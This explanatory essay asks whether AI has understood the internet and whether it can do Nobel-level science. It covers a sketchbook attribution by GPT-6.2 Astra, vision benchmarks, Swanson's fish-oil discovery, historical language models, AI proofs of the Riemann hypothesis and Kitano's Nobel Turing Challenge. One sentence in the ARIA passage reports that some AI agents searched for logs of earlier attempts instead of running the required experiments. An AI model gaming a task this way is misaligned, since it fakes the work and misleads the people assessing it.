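A case from autumn 2026 lacked that feature. Yale University's Beinecke Library owns an anonymous sketchbook from an 1808 journey between Montreal and Fort William, on Lake Superior. Of its 84 pages, 34 have drawings, and only three of the drawings are dated, according to unwire.hk's *教授稱 GPT-6.2 Astra 22 分鐘追查匿名素描本 作者或是法國子爵* (2026). Historians value it because it shows places around the Great Lakes that were destroyed a few years later. Thousands of people travelled the route each year, and any of them might have drawn it.

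Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, had been trying to identify the sketchbook's artist since 2022. In October 2026 he got early access to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and gave it images of the book. Antena 3's *Noul model OpenAi, GPT-6.2 Astra, a rezolvat un mister istoric* reproduces his short prompt. In it he explained where the book was and how he had come across it, and mentioned two men who might be connected with it, Kendall and Berczy, but both were false leads. After 22 minutes the model named the vicomte de Chabot, a French aristocrat and British army officer whom Humphries had never heard of.

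CzechCrunch's *Jako nejlepší detektiv na světě* sets out the route to the answer:

1. The model ruled out Kendall and Berczy, because both were somewhere else on the dates in the sketchbook.
2. It found an entry in the diary of Joseph Frobisher, a Montreal fur merchant, recording that Chabot had left Lachine for the west on 6 June 1808. A drawing of the Ottawa River bears a date five days later.
3. In a collection of letters published almost a century ago, it found a trader's mention of meeting Chabot at Fort St. Joseph, further along the route.
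4. A footnote in a 2014 doctoral thesis on French nobles who had fled the Revolution mentioned a travel diary by Chabot. The model traced a microfilm of it to Cleveland State University and suggested that Humphries order a copy.

Humphries at first thought the answer was too unlikely to be right. When the copy arrived, its handwriting matched the captions in the sketchbook and its itinerary matched the dated drawings. Chabot wrote on 18 June that he "took a sketch" at Fort St. Joseph, and a drawing at Yale shows the view he described. Yale has not formally confirmed the attribution, but the evidence for it is very strong.

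The model could not have recalled this answer, because nobody had published it. Each piece was available, but in sources that different groups of scholars read. Historians of the fur trade seldom look at theses about French exiles, and the thesis writer had no reason to think about a sketchbook at Yale. The model had to form a guess from weak evidence, follow it through several documents and find a way to check it, which is much of what people ordinarily mean by understanding a body of writing.

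Humphries still chose the problem, ordered the diary and compared the handwriting. According to unwire.hk, he told interviewers that a person could have done the same research but would have needed years to check the hundreds of names in the documents. The steps described above are also partly a reconstruction, since Humphries concedes that the model's inner workings are not entirely clear, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-6.2 makes 'significant historical discovery' in only 22 minutes*.

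One success is also weak evidence of how often such searches work. Humphries had asked the model other questions about fur trade documents, and for some it offered only cautious guesses about who wrote them, according to 24tv.ua's *Найновіша модель OpenAI за 20 хвилин знайшла автора таємничого альбому 1808 року*. He does not think such models are ready for deep historical interpretation. When he repeated the sketchbook test with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, it named Chabot after about 35 minutes but did not find the diary. The second result makes it less likely that the first model named Chabot by luck, but without the diary Chabot would have remained a plausible guess.

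### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The same generation of models makes mistakes that a child would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs at the front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

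To write the test, the researchers at Google started from mistakes that people had shared on social media and sorted them by skill. They then wrote new starting questions for each skill and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Reviewers also had to agree that each question was simple, that anyone could solve it and that a failure would look absurd. The questions come in 136 families of four (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Each family has one starting question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

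The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, their average fell to 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. The drop is partly arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time on unrelated questions will get four in a row right only 89% of the time, but most adults would expect to count mugs correctly every time.

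These questions make the models look worse than they would in everyday use, because every family of questions was developed from one that some model had already answered incorrectly. The pattern of errors is more informative than the totals. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, probably because a model that misreads a picture at the start bases its later reasoning on that mistake.

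Results on other vision tests are mixed. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, and the best of eight models solved 65.6% of them within three tries. But it includes only questions that people had shown they could solve, so people were bound to do better. In *FlowBench* (2026), which tests judgements about where things are, GPT-6 Astra beat people in every category on pictures of real scenes. It scored 94.2% to their 87.2% on questions such as which object is closer, and 85.6% to their 71.3% on questions such as how many objects lie within a certain distance. On simulated scenes, people did better than all the standard models. The people and the models answered different selections of questions, so the comparison is rough.

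Current models are better than people at some visual judgements and worse at others that people find trivial. These failures are a serious gap for a milestone about the whole internet, because so much of the internet is pictures and video.

### Is prediction a kind of understanding?

Some critics think that none of these scores could show understanding, because a language model only predicts text. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued this in 2020 with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually starts answering in place of one of the people. It handles small talk well, but when the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't give a useful answer because it has never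 encountered a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning, which depends on a connection with things outside language.

The usual reply is that predicting text well enough requires a model of whatever the text is about. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a detective story whose last line reveals the murderer's name. To predict that name, a reader has to have followed the clues. A 2022 experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues gives this some support. They trained a small model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They found that they could read the position of the pieces from the numbers inside the model. When they altered those numbers to represent a different position, the model chose moves that were legal in the new position,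 which showed that it had built something like a board and was using it to choose moves.

Othello has 64 squares and a few exact rules, so this experiment cannot show that a model forms an equally good picture of medicine or politics. It does refute the claim that prediction can produce only surface patterns. The storage measurements are also evidence against that claim, because a model that can store less than 1% of its corpus cannot be retrieving most of its answers from stored text. The octopus comparison is also less accurate now, because many models train on images as well as text and can act through tools and receive the results.

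The rest of the objection depends on what "understand" means. If understanding requires conscious experience, or having lived in the physical world, then no exam can establish it and forecasters cannot use it as a milestone. If it means being able to explain, connect and apply what one has read, the tests are relevant, and current models have a good deal of it. Their understanding is less even than a person's. A model that can trace an anonymous artist through four archives may still miscount the mugs on a table, a mistake that a person capable of the same research would not usually make.

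### Which senses of the milestone AI has met

An AI with a search tool comes close to Page's original idea of an engine that could answer almost any question from the web, if the question is in text and someone has published the answer or its pieces. In this sense, AI has largely met the milestone. It can also explain what it finds and connect it with facts from other documents, often faster than a specialist could.

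AI has not read and understood the internet in the more literal senses. No published corpus contains all public text, no model could store such a corpus, and even the best models forget or never learn many rare facts. They are also inconsistent, so answering one question correctly does not mean they will answer the next one correctly, especially when a picture is involved.

Understanding the internet can also mean knowing which of two contradictory pages to believe, which is harder to assess. SimpleQA and BrowseComp use questions with a single agreed answer, so a high score on either shows little about how a model handles subjects on which web pages disagree.

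## Does knowing what has been written lead to new discoveries?

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued in his 1986 essay "Undiscovered public knowledge" that libraries hold discoveries nobody has made yet. One group of researchers publishes half of an answer, another group publishes the other half, and nobody reads both. Nobody can prove that a literature search has found everything relevant, so Swanson thought there must be many such cases. The vicomte de Chabot's sketchbook was one of them. If they are common, an AI that understood the whole internet could make discoveries just by combining the halves.

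### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* describes Swanson's method, which connects three terms. If one set of articles links A to B, and another links B to C, then A may affect C, even if no article mentions A and C together. The inference about kale, calcium and osteoporosis has the same form, but people already knew its conclusion.

Swanson's best-known case concerned Raynaud's syndrome, in which the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes tighten too much in the cold. There were about 2,000 articles on the syndrome and about 1,000 on dietary fish oil, and the two groups of researchers took almost no notice of each other. The articles on fish oil reported that it makes blood less thick, platelets (the cells that start clots) less likely to clump, and blood vessels less prone to tighten. The Raynaud's articles described patients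 with thick blood, sticky platelets and over-reactive vessels. Swanson proposed that fish oil might help these patients.

This was only a hypothesis. Thick blood might be a result of the syndrome and not a cause, or the effect of fish oil might be too small to matter. Doctors at Albany Medical College tested fish oil in a controlled trial with 32 patients. According to a letter Swanson wrote to an information science journal, they concluded that it may help patients tolerate cold and delay the tightening of their blood vessels. The full report, published in 1989, found the benefit only in patients whose Raynaud's had no underlying disease. The trial was small, but Swanson had no medical training and had got the idea entirely from reading. He later used the same method to link magnesium with migraine.

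The method is hard to automate because it produces too many candidates. If fish oil has links to 100 things, and each of those has links to 100 more, there are 10,000 two-step paths to check, and most are useless. Swanson found the fish oil connection partly by luck. Cameron, Bodenreider and colleagues (2013), in *A graph-based recovery and decomposition of Swanson's hypothesis using semantic predications*, recovered it semi-automatically from simple statements extracted from medical articles and a structured store of background knowledge, but they already knew which connection they were looking for.

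### Why had language models not made such connections?

Language models seemed well suited to this work because their training data included both kinds of article. In the August 2023 podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". Patel thought that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice when a drug for one disease fitted the symptoms of another.

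Amodei's main answer was that the models were not yet skilled enough. They showed ordinary creativity, such as writing a sonnet in the style of a particular novelist, and he expected larger models to do better. He admitted that he could not fully explain why their enormous knowledge didn't already give them an advantage. He thought biology was the most promising field because it depends on knowing many facts, while physics depends more on thinking of the right formula. He said models were "just on the cusp" of putting biological facts together.

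It is also doubtful that people do what Patel described. Nobody has memorised the whole medical literature, so nobody knows what such a person would notice. People who know a lot still miss most of the connections between the things they know, and usually find one only after working on a problem for a long time. Thousands of doctors could have looked up both halves of Swanson's hypothesis before 1986.

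The pseudonymous writer Gwern took up Patel's question in the essay *LLM Daydreaming* and suggested that models lack two things, learning from experience and background thinking. Models don't learn from experience because their parameters do not change after training. Gwern compares them to people with amnesia who cannot form new memories, and knows of no such person who has produced a major new idea. Models also lack the background thinking that people do when their minds wander, which occasionally produces an idea unrelated to the task at hand. A model runs only when prompted, and then it works on that prompt.

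Gwern proposes a "daydreaming loop" to fill this gap:

1. A program picks two items at random from a large store of facts and ideas.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that is not obvious.
3. A second model, acting as a critic, scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds good results to the store, where later rounds can combine them with everything else.

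A store of *n* items contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. A million items therefore make about 500 billion pairs, and each new idea adds another million. Nearly all the pairs are worthless, so the process would be expensive. Gwern guesses that it might make a model 20 or even 100 times as costly to run, and few users would pay that for an occasional insight. The loop also depends heavily on its critic. If the critic accepted plausible nonsense, the program would store it and build on it, as NELL did with its mistake about cookies. Gwern suggests that some results might need outside review to prevent this.

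The amnesia argument looks weaker than it did. In a second interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), Amodei pointed out that models learn and adapt well within a long context window. A model working on a problem for hours can use what it found in the first hour, although it will have forgotten those findings by the next conversation.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, puts more of the blame on how developers measure models. Benchmarks reward correct answers to questions somebody else asked. Wolf wants tests of whether a model can challenge its training data or ask a question that opens a new line of research. The sketchbook case fits this explanation, because the model identified the artist only after Humphries asked who it was.

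### Could a model from 1911 discover general relativity?

Wolf suggested testing a model on a discovery it could not have read about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a specific version of this test in February 2026, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. An AI would be trained only on knowledge available up to 1911, to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system able to do this would be AGI.

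General relativity explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Many of its ingredients were in print by 1911. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905 and realised in 1907 that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit shifted slightly more than Newton's law of gravity allowed. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, but Einstein knew little of it until his mathematician friend Marcel Grossmann directed him to it in 1912. This part of the discovery connected two separate literatures, much as Swanson's did.

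In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) of Google DeepMind argues that language models are good at induction (finding patterns in data) and rapidly improving at deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions), but have no mechanism for abduction (inventing an explanation). His example is general relativity, which Einstein could not have found by looking for patterns because he had very little data that called for it.

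Even plentiful data may fit more than one explanation. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* gives the example of an 1887 experiment by Albert Michelson and Edward Morley, which found no sign of the Earth's motion through the "ether", a substance that was supposed to carry light. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that objects shrink in their direction of travel by just enough to hide this motion. Einstein's special relativity explained the result without an ether. A program judged only on how well it predicted the measurements would have scored equally well with either theory.

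*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to other breakthroughs, such as evolution and quantum mechanics. The AI could ask for experiments, and people would tell it if an experiment had not been possible at the time. This is fairer than relying on text alone, since scientists do not work only from books. But the people running the test know the answer and could easily give it away. If they asked the AI whether gravity might be a form of curvature, they would be supplying the hardest step.

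Passing would be very strong evidence of originality. Failing would mean much less, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

### Language models trained on old text

Several groups have begun training language models only on historical text. The largest such model in April 2026 was talkie, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913, about one six-hundredth of what DeepSeek used for V4-Pro. The paper compares TypewriterLM with four other historical models on two tests. In one, the models had to explain and date events from before their training cutoff. The other was a multiple-choice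 test of grade-school science, on which guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Past events explained and dated correctly | Science questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 34.5% | 55.8% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 6.2% | 43.3% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 5.6% | 36.7% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 0.2% | 33.9% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 0% | 30.3% |

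Qwen3-4B, a small modern model with 4 billion parameters, got 77.4% on the science test. Some of the difference comes from the benchmarks' modern wording. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a test of everyday common sense in old-fashioned prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%, which was still well ahead. A system that does poorly at school science will not derive general relativity, so running Hassabis's test on these models would reveal little about whether language models can make discoveries.

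The weakness comes partly from the shortage of text and partly from its poor quality. Computers have to convert scanned pages into text, and older conversion software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on this text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on copies that people had typed out. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to 70%. The researchers think they can collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

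One result is a small sign that a model can go beyond its training text. Levine and colleagues gave talkie examples of programs in Python, a language invented about 60 years after talkie's training cutoff. In one problem, they showed it a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function. The answer only required changing a plus sign to a minus sign, and the other programs that talkie and similar models got right were just as simple. But talkie could not have copied the solution from any text of its time.

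Keeping later knowledge out has been difficult. An earlier version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed his laws, and the current one knows some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Old books often contain modern introductions and footnotes. Luo and colleagues traced leaks in TypewriterLM about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to journals that their library had catalogued under the year of the first issue. The newest software for reading scans is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to judge talkie's answers during post-training, which made talkie's behaviour more modern. Luo and colleagues avoided some of this by training TypewriterLM on answers that used only words from the historical source passage and a short list of common words such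 as "the".

TypewriterLM gave a full correct answer for no more than 0.1% of the tested events after its cutoff. But it could explain and date only 6.2% of earlier events, which its corpus was supposed to cover, so it could have been trained on a good deal of text about later events without the test detecting it. This matters for Hassabis's test because a few pages on relativity might be enough to spoil it. Telling a modern model to ignore everything after 1911 is no substitute for keeping later text out of its training data, because such instructions do not reliably remove the later knowledge, especially when it bears only indirectly on the question (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026).

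Researchers can invent a world whose laws nobody has written down, instead of relying on past discoveries. ARIA (2026), a British government research funder, gives AI agents simulated worlds with hidden rules that they must work out through experiments. But in early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

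A study from 2025 used a simulated world to ask whether a model that predicts well has found the law behind its predictions. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It could predict how a planet would move around its star but could not reproduce the physical laws responsible, as Scientific American's *Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?* reports. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r* is

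*F* = *G* *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *G* is a constant. The researchers trained the model a little further to estimate this force, then searched for a formula that fitted its estimates. They got a meaningless one, and a different sample of solar systems produced a different formula.

This is good evidence that accurate prediction doesn't require knowing the underlying law. Similarly, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately about 70 years before Newton published the law of gravity.

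The study is much weaker evidence about whether AI can discover laws. The model was small, its developers trained it only to predict positions, and it could not run experiments or test a formula. A system built to look for formulas can do far better. In 2019 the physicist Max Tegmark and his student Silviu-Marian Udrescu generated data from 100 equations in a physics textbook, and their program recovered all 100, according to the Deccan Herald. Unlike Newton, Tegmark and Udrescu had already chosen the quantities to measure and knew that a short formula connected them, which made the task easier.

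The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati draws a broader conclusion from failures like the one with orbits. He told Scientific American that people use their experience of the world to work out basic principles and ask original questions, while an AI knows the world only through its data. He regarded talk of a machine making a Nobel-worthy discovery without human scientists as hype.

### Do the proofs of 2026 contain new ideas?

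Patel's complaint no longer applies to mathematics, where experience of the physical world matters least. AI solved hundreds of long-standing open problems between September and late November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times. Two of the results concern the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 statement about a function closely connected with the prime numbers. The function equals zero at infinitely many points. Under the hypothesis, all of these points except a simple, well-understood set lie on a single line, where a coordinate called the real part is exactly 1/2. The weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that the real part never exceeds some fixed number below 1.

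An OpenAI model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October, in a 199-page paper that mathematicians could read. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford, who had never expected to see the problem solved in his lifetime, said the proof used "a lot of things that people had toyed with" but had not managed to put together. This is the kind of connection Patel had asked about. If Keating is right, mathematicians had underestimated how far existing ideas could go.

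In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said he was fairly sure that proving the Riemann hypothesis would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Claude and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November. Keating's first impression was that their proof used "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's, but those ingredients could still be old ones.

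Experts cannot yet tell, because Alpöge published the proof without an ordinary explanation, as 17 million lines of computer code that other computers checked. James Maynard, also at Oxford, said in November that it was too early to separate any new theory from existing techniques. In December he said that nobody yet fully understood the proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem* reports that Alpöge has acknowledged that he too lacks a comprehensive understanding of the mathematics. Researchers are now preparing shorter versions, which should make the question easier to settle.

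If the proof contains new ideas, some of them may be Alpöge's. According to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, the mathematician Steven Strogatz thought it was clear that Alpöge had played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore. Originality is also a matter of degree. Einstein took the geometry of general relativity from mathematicians, but few people would call his theory unoriginal for that reason.

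Mathematics has a great advantage over the field Amodei had thought most promising, because a computer can check every step of a proof. A system can therefore try enormous numbers of combinations and keep only what works. The proof checker serves as the reliable critic that Gwern's daydreaming loop needs. To test Swanson's idea about fish oil, doctors had to recruit patients and chill their hands, and the drugs that AI systems now propose from the medical literature also need trials.

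According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis also thinks it is not enough for an AI to solve a conjecture, because real breakthroughs require posing new ones as well. In this case, Bernhard Riemann had posed the conjecture 167 years earlier.

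## What would count as Nobel-level autonomous science?

Posing good problems is one of several jobs an AI might have to do itself before its research counts as both Nobel-level and autonomous. People who set this goal disagree about which jobs those are, and about whether the AI has to win the prize. Hiroaki Kitano's Nobel Turing Challenge is the fullest statement of the goal.

### The Nobel Turing Challenge

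Kitano first proposed the challenge for biomedical research, which he thought had become too much for human researchers to handle. In *Artificial Intelligence to Win the Nobel Prize and Beyond*, Kitano (2016) pointed out that scientists publish more than a million papers a year, far more than anyone can read. Papers also omit details, which readers fill in from their own knowledge. One of his examples is a sentence reporting that a protein called Msn5 exports two other proteins from the nucleus of a cell. The sentence leaves out where they go and whether every form of Msn5 can do this. Language also introduces bias, because it sorts complicated biology into a few coarse categories. And when most reports on a question agree, scientists may dismiss the exceptions as errors, although one of them could be the start of a major discovery.

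Language models have since made the reading problem much less serious. They help less with the gaps and biases, because they learn from the same papers.

Kitano (2021), in *Nobel Turing Challenge*, extended the goal to other sciences and proposed that AI systems should do research autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. He divided this into two goals. The first is an AI that does research with a high degree of autonomy and makes many discoveries. The second is an AI that chooses its topics strategically and explains to people why its discoveries matter and how it made them.

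The Nobel Turing Challenge has "Turing" in its name because such a system might be indistinguishable from a top scientist. It could then pass the Feigenbaum test, a version of the Turing test in which an expert judges a conversation about their own field. Kitano leaves open whether this would happen, since an AI might make discoveries in a recognisably different way. He would welcome that, because he hopes for a new form of science. Making great discoveries is therefore a separate achievement from resembling a great scientist. For example, an AI that tested a million hypotheses in a month would be easy to tell from a person.

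Kitano calls the prize a "symbolic target", and a single discovery would not satisfy him. But he does imagine that an AI could become a candidate by accident if its developer published its work under an invented name. People took Bitcoin seriously even though nobody knows who its inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, is. Kitano would consider the challenge practically achieved once the Nobel committee had to worry about confusion over who its candidates were.

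### Testing as many hypotheses as possible

Most scientists pick questions that seem likely to lead to important discoveries. Kitano wants an AI to generate and test as many hypotheses as it can, without first judging their importance. He reasons that a major discovery may depend on several earlier ones that looked worthless, and a scientist who follows only promising leads will stop before reaching it.

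The obvious objection is that this approach is hopelessly inefficient, and that science depends on asking the right question. Kitano replies that early AI researchers said much the same about chess, and massive computation and machine learning proved them wrong. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started from random moves and became stronger than an earlier version that had learned from human games.

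He concedes that science differs from games in three ways. Go has a finite number of possible positions, about 10¹⁷⁰, while the number of possible hypotheses may be infinite. The record of a game is exact, but scientific papers contain mistakes and even fabrications. Testing a hypothesis is slow and expensive if it requires an experiment.

The most serious of these problems is the time that experiments take. A laboratory that tested 1,000 pairs of ideas a day would need more than a million years to test the 500 billion in Gwern's example. An AI therefore has to choose what to test, which brings back much of the judgement that Kitano wanted to do without. He partly accepts this. He would begin with hypotheses about the molecular mechanisms behind biological processes, and he calls for research on how to sample the rest.

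Wide searches can produce Nobel-quality work. Cristianini, in *AI could soon be making major scientific discoveries*, notes that people found the malaria drug artemisinin and the early antibiotic prontosil partly by systematic screening, and both discoveries led to Nobel Prizes.

### Four readings of the milestone

A forecast about an AI doing Nobel-level science could mean any of these:

- An AI receives a Nobel Prize.
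- An AI produces a result that deserves one, whoever gets the credit.
- An AI carries out a whole research project without human direction.
- An AI has the general ability of a Nobel laureate, whether or not it has discovered anything.

An AI could meet one standard for Nobel-level autonomous science without meeting the others. In August 2024, according to Cristianini, researchers demonstrated an AI system that carried out an investigation in computer science and wrote a paper about it. This was close to a whole project, but the work was nowhere near good enough for a prize. A program that screens drugs might find a cure for a major disease and be unable to do anything else. An AI with a laureate's ability might be used only to answer customers' questions. And an AI could make a great discovery by itself and get no prize, because the rules exclude it.

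Kitano's challenge requires a Nobel-worthy result and a high degree of autonomy. This is the most useful version for judging scientific progress, but someone has to judge how valuable the result is and how much of the work the AI did. A prize awarded to an AI would be easier to verify, but it would also depend on the Nobel rules.

### Who can win, and for what

Alfred Nobel's 1895 will gives the science prizes to "the person" who made the most important discovery in physics, chemistry, or physiology or medicine. Under the Nobel Foundation's statutes, no more than three people can share a prize, and the committees cannot consider work by someone who has died. A qualified person has to nominate each candidate, and nobody can nominate themselves. Each awarding body may decide whether its prize can go to an institution or association, but only the peace prize has gone to one.

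An AI is neither a living person nor an organisation. Cristianini asks whether the peace prize, which can go to institutions, could one day go to an AI. That might depend on whether the law recognised the AI as a person. The awarding bodies could also change the statutes, which would take at least three of their five votes.

For now, a committee would probably give the prize to the people behind the AI. The 2026 physics prize went to Francis Halzen alone for his part in IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. Dharmapalan objects in *Why is the nobel still Individual?* (2026) that IceCube was the work of hundreds of people. Halzen thought of using the ice as a detector, according to CityNews' *A list of this year's Nobel Prize winners* (2026). If ideas and leadership earn the credit, a person who thought of a project could win even if an AI did everything else.

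The quality of the work is harder to define. Bengt Nordén, a former chair of the Nobel Committee for Chemistry, told Scientific American that he looks for a discovery that is useful, has a large impact and opens a door to further scientific understanding. Nobody can fully apply these criteria when a paper appears, because they depend largely on what other people later do with it.

There is also no Nobel Prize for mathematics, the subject in which AI had made its most impressive discoveries by December 2026. SciLogs' *No Nobel Prize for Mathematics?* suggests that Nobel probably did not think mathematics met his main criterion of bringing the "greatest benefit" to humankind. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis therefore cannot win a Nobel Prize, although the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a prize for one.

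### The wait for a prize

Nobel wanted to reward work from the preceding year, but the statutes allow older work if its significance has only recently become clear. Before 1940, only 11% of physics prizes, 15% of chemistry prizes and 24% of medicine prizes came more than 20 years after the discovery, according to Business Standard. By 1985 the figures had risen to 60%, 52% and 45%. Scientific American's *Nobel Prizes Are Taking Longer to Award Groundbreaking Research* reports an average wait of 30 years in chemistry and 26 in medicine in the decade before 2023.

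The wait between a discovery and its Nobel Prize has varied a good deal in recent years. The 2025 physics prize was for work from 1984, according to The Daily Free Press. NDTV's *Nobel Prize 2026* (2026) says IceCube had detected 28 high-energy neutrinos from space within two years of its completion in 2011, so Halzen waited about 13 years. The inventors of CRISPR gene editing waited eight years.

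One reason for the delay is caution. In *Could an AI ever win a Nobel prize?* (Grove, 2026), Omar Yaghi, who shared the 2025 chemistry prize, says that a committee has to know a discovery is not "a flash in the pan", and that proving it is useful to society takes time.

These delays make Kitano's 2050 date harder to meet than it looks. After an average wait, a prize in 2050 would reward chemistry from about 2020 or medicine from about 2024. An AI that makes a prizewinning discovery in 2040 would need unusually quick recognition to win by 2050. The date of an AI's first prize would therefore be a poor guide to when AI became good enough to win one.

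### The 2024 prizes and the steps of autonomy

AI has already featured in two Nobel Prizes. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) gave the 2024 physics prize to John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton for work on AI, specifically discoveries that made machine learning with neural networks possible. Hopfield created a network that can store and reconstruct patterns, and Hinton invented a method that lets a network find features in data that nobody specified in advance.

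The chemistry prize that year rewarded work done with AI. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave half of it to David Baker for designing new proteins and the other half to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind for predicting the structures of existing proteins with their AI system, AlphaFold2. No Nobel Prize has yet gone to a project that an AI directed.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The biologist Ardem Patapoutian told Kumar (2026), in *Nobel laureates in Dubai*, that working out one shape by experiment used to take a graduate student five or six years. Researchers had been trying since the 1970s to predict a protein's shape from the order of its amino acids. Hassabis and Jumper presented AlphaFold2 in 2020, and it has since predicted the structures of nearly all 200 million known proteins, according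 to Complexity Digest's *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024).

Dividing the project into steps shows how much of it the AI did:

1. **Choosing the question.** People did this. The problem was already famous, and DeepMind's researchers decided to work on it.
2. **Choosing the approach.** People did this too. They designed the network and trained it on structures that other scientists had found by experiment. They also gave it related proteins from other species, because amino acids that change together over the course of evolution often touch in the folded protein.
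3. **Doing the work.** AlphaFold2 predicted the structures. Nobody had given it rules for getting from a sequence to a shape, so it had to learn the connection in training.
4. **Checking the result.** This was mostly up to people. In a 2020 competition, the organisers gave each team sequences whose structures were not yet public and compared the predictions with experiments. AlphaFold2's median score was about 92 out of 100. It also estimates how reliable each part of a prediction is, but it took experiments to show that these estimates were worth trusting.
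5. **Explaining the result.** People wrote the papers. AlphaFold2 predicts the final shape of a protein but doesn't explain how the chain gets there.

AlphaFold2 did only one of the five steps, but people had failed at that step for decades. Counting steps is therefore a bad way to measure autonomy. Listing the human decisions without which the project would have failed is more informative, and AlphaFold2 depended on many of them.

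Kitano separates autonomy from automation. A laboratory robot that runs thousands of experiments without help is only automated if people designed the problem and the procedure in detail. In a semi-autonomous project, people say what to investigate and the AI works out how. Kitano's example is asking an AI to find ways to turn one type of cell into another. AlphaFold2 fell short of this because people chose its method. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came closer, although Levent Alpöge guided the approach.

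Kitano thinks complete autonomy may be impossible because the owner's intentions will influence even an AI left to explore freely. No human scientist is completely autonomous either, since funders decide which projects to pay for and other laboratories repeat the important experiments. A fair standard would allow an AI the same help that an independent human scientist gets.

This matters most when people check the AI's results. Georg Nagel, who shared the 2026 medicine prize, said of AI's answers that "we have to check if this is really true", according to Geo News' *AI can be new beginning for science, say Nobel medicine laureates* (2026). Scientists should check each other's answers too, so an outside check does not by itself make a discovery less autonomous. A discovery is less autonomous if the AI could not tell its good results from its bad ones and people had to sort them.

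### A laureate's general ability

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei defined "powerful AI" by what a system can do, without requiring it to have discovered anything. Amodei (2026) repeated the definition in full in *The Adolescence of Technology*, along with his summary of it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The definition has six properties, and the right-hand column below gives suggested evidence for each.

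| Property | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, mathematics, engineering and writing | It solves open problems in several fields, and specialists judge the work without knowing who did it |
| It can use everything a person working remotely uses, including video, a keyboard and the internet, with more skill than the most capable people | It beats leading professionals at a wide range of the same remote jobs |
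| It works alone on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and asks for clarification when necessary | It finishes projects lasting several weeks, and a full log shows how often people stepped in |
| It has no body, but can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer | It runs experiments successfully in a laboratory that is new to it |
| It can run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed | Its developer has enough chips for that many copies, and outsiders measure their speed |
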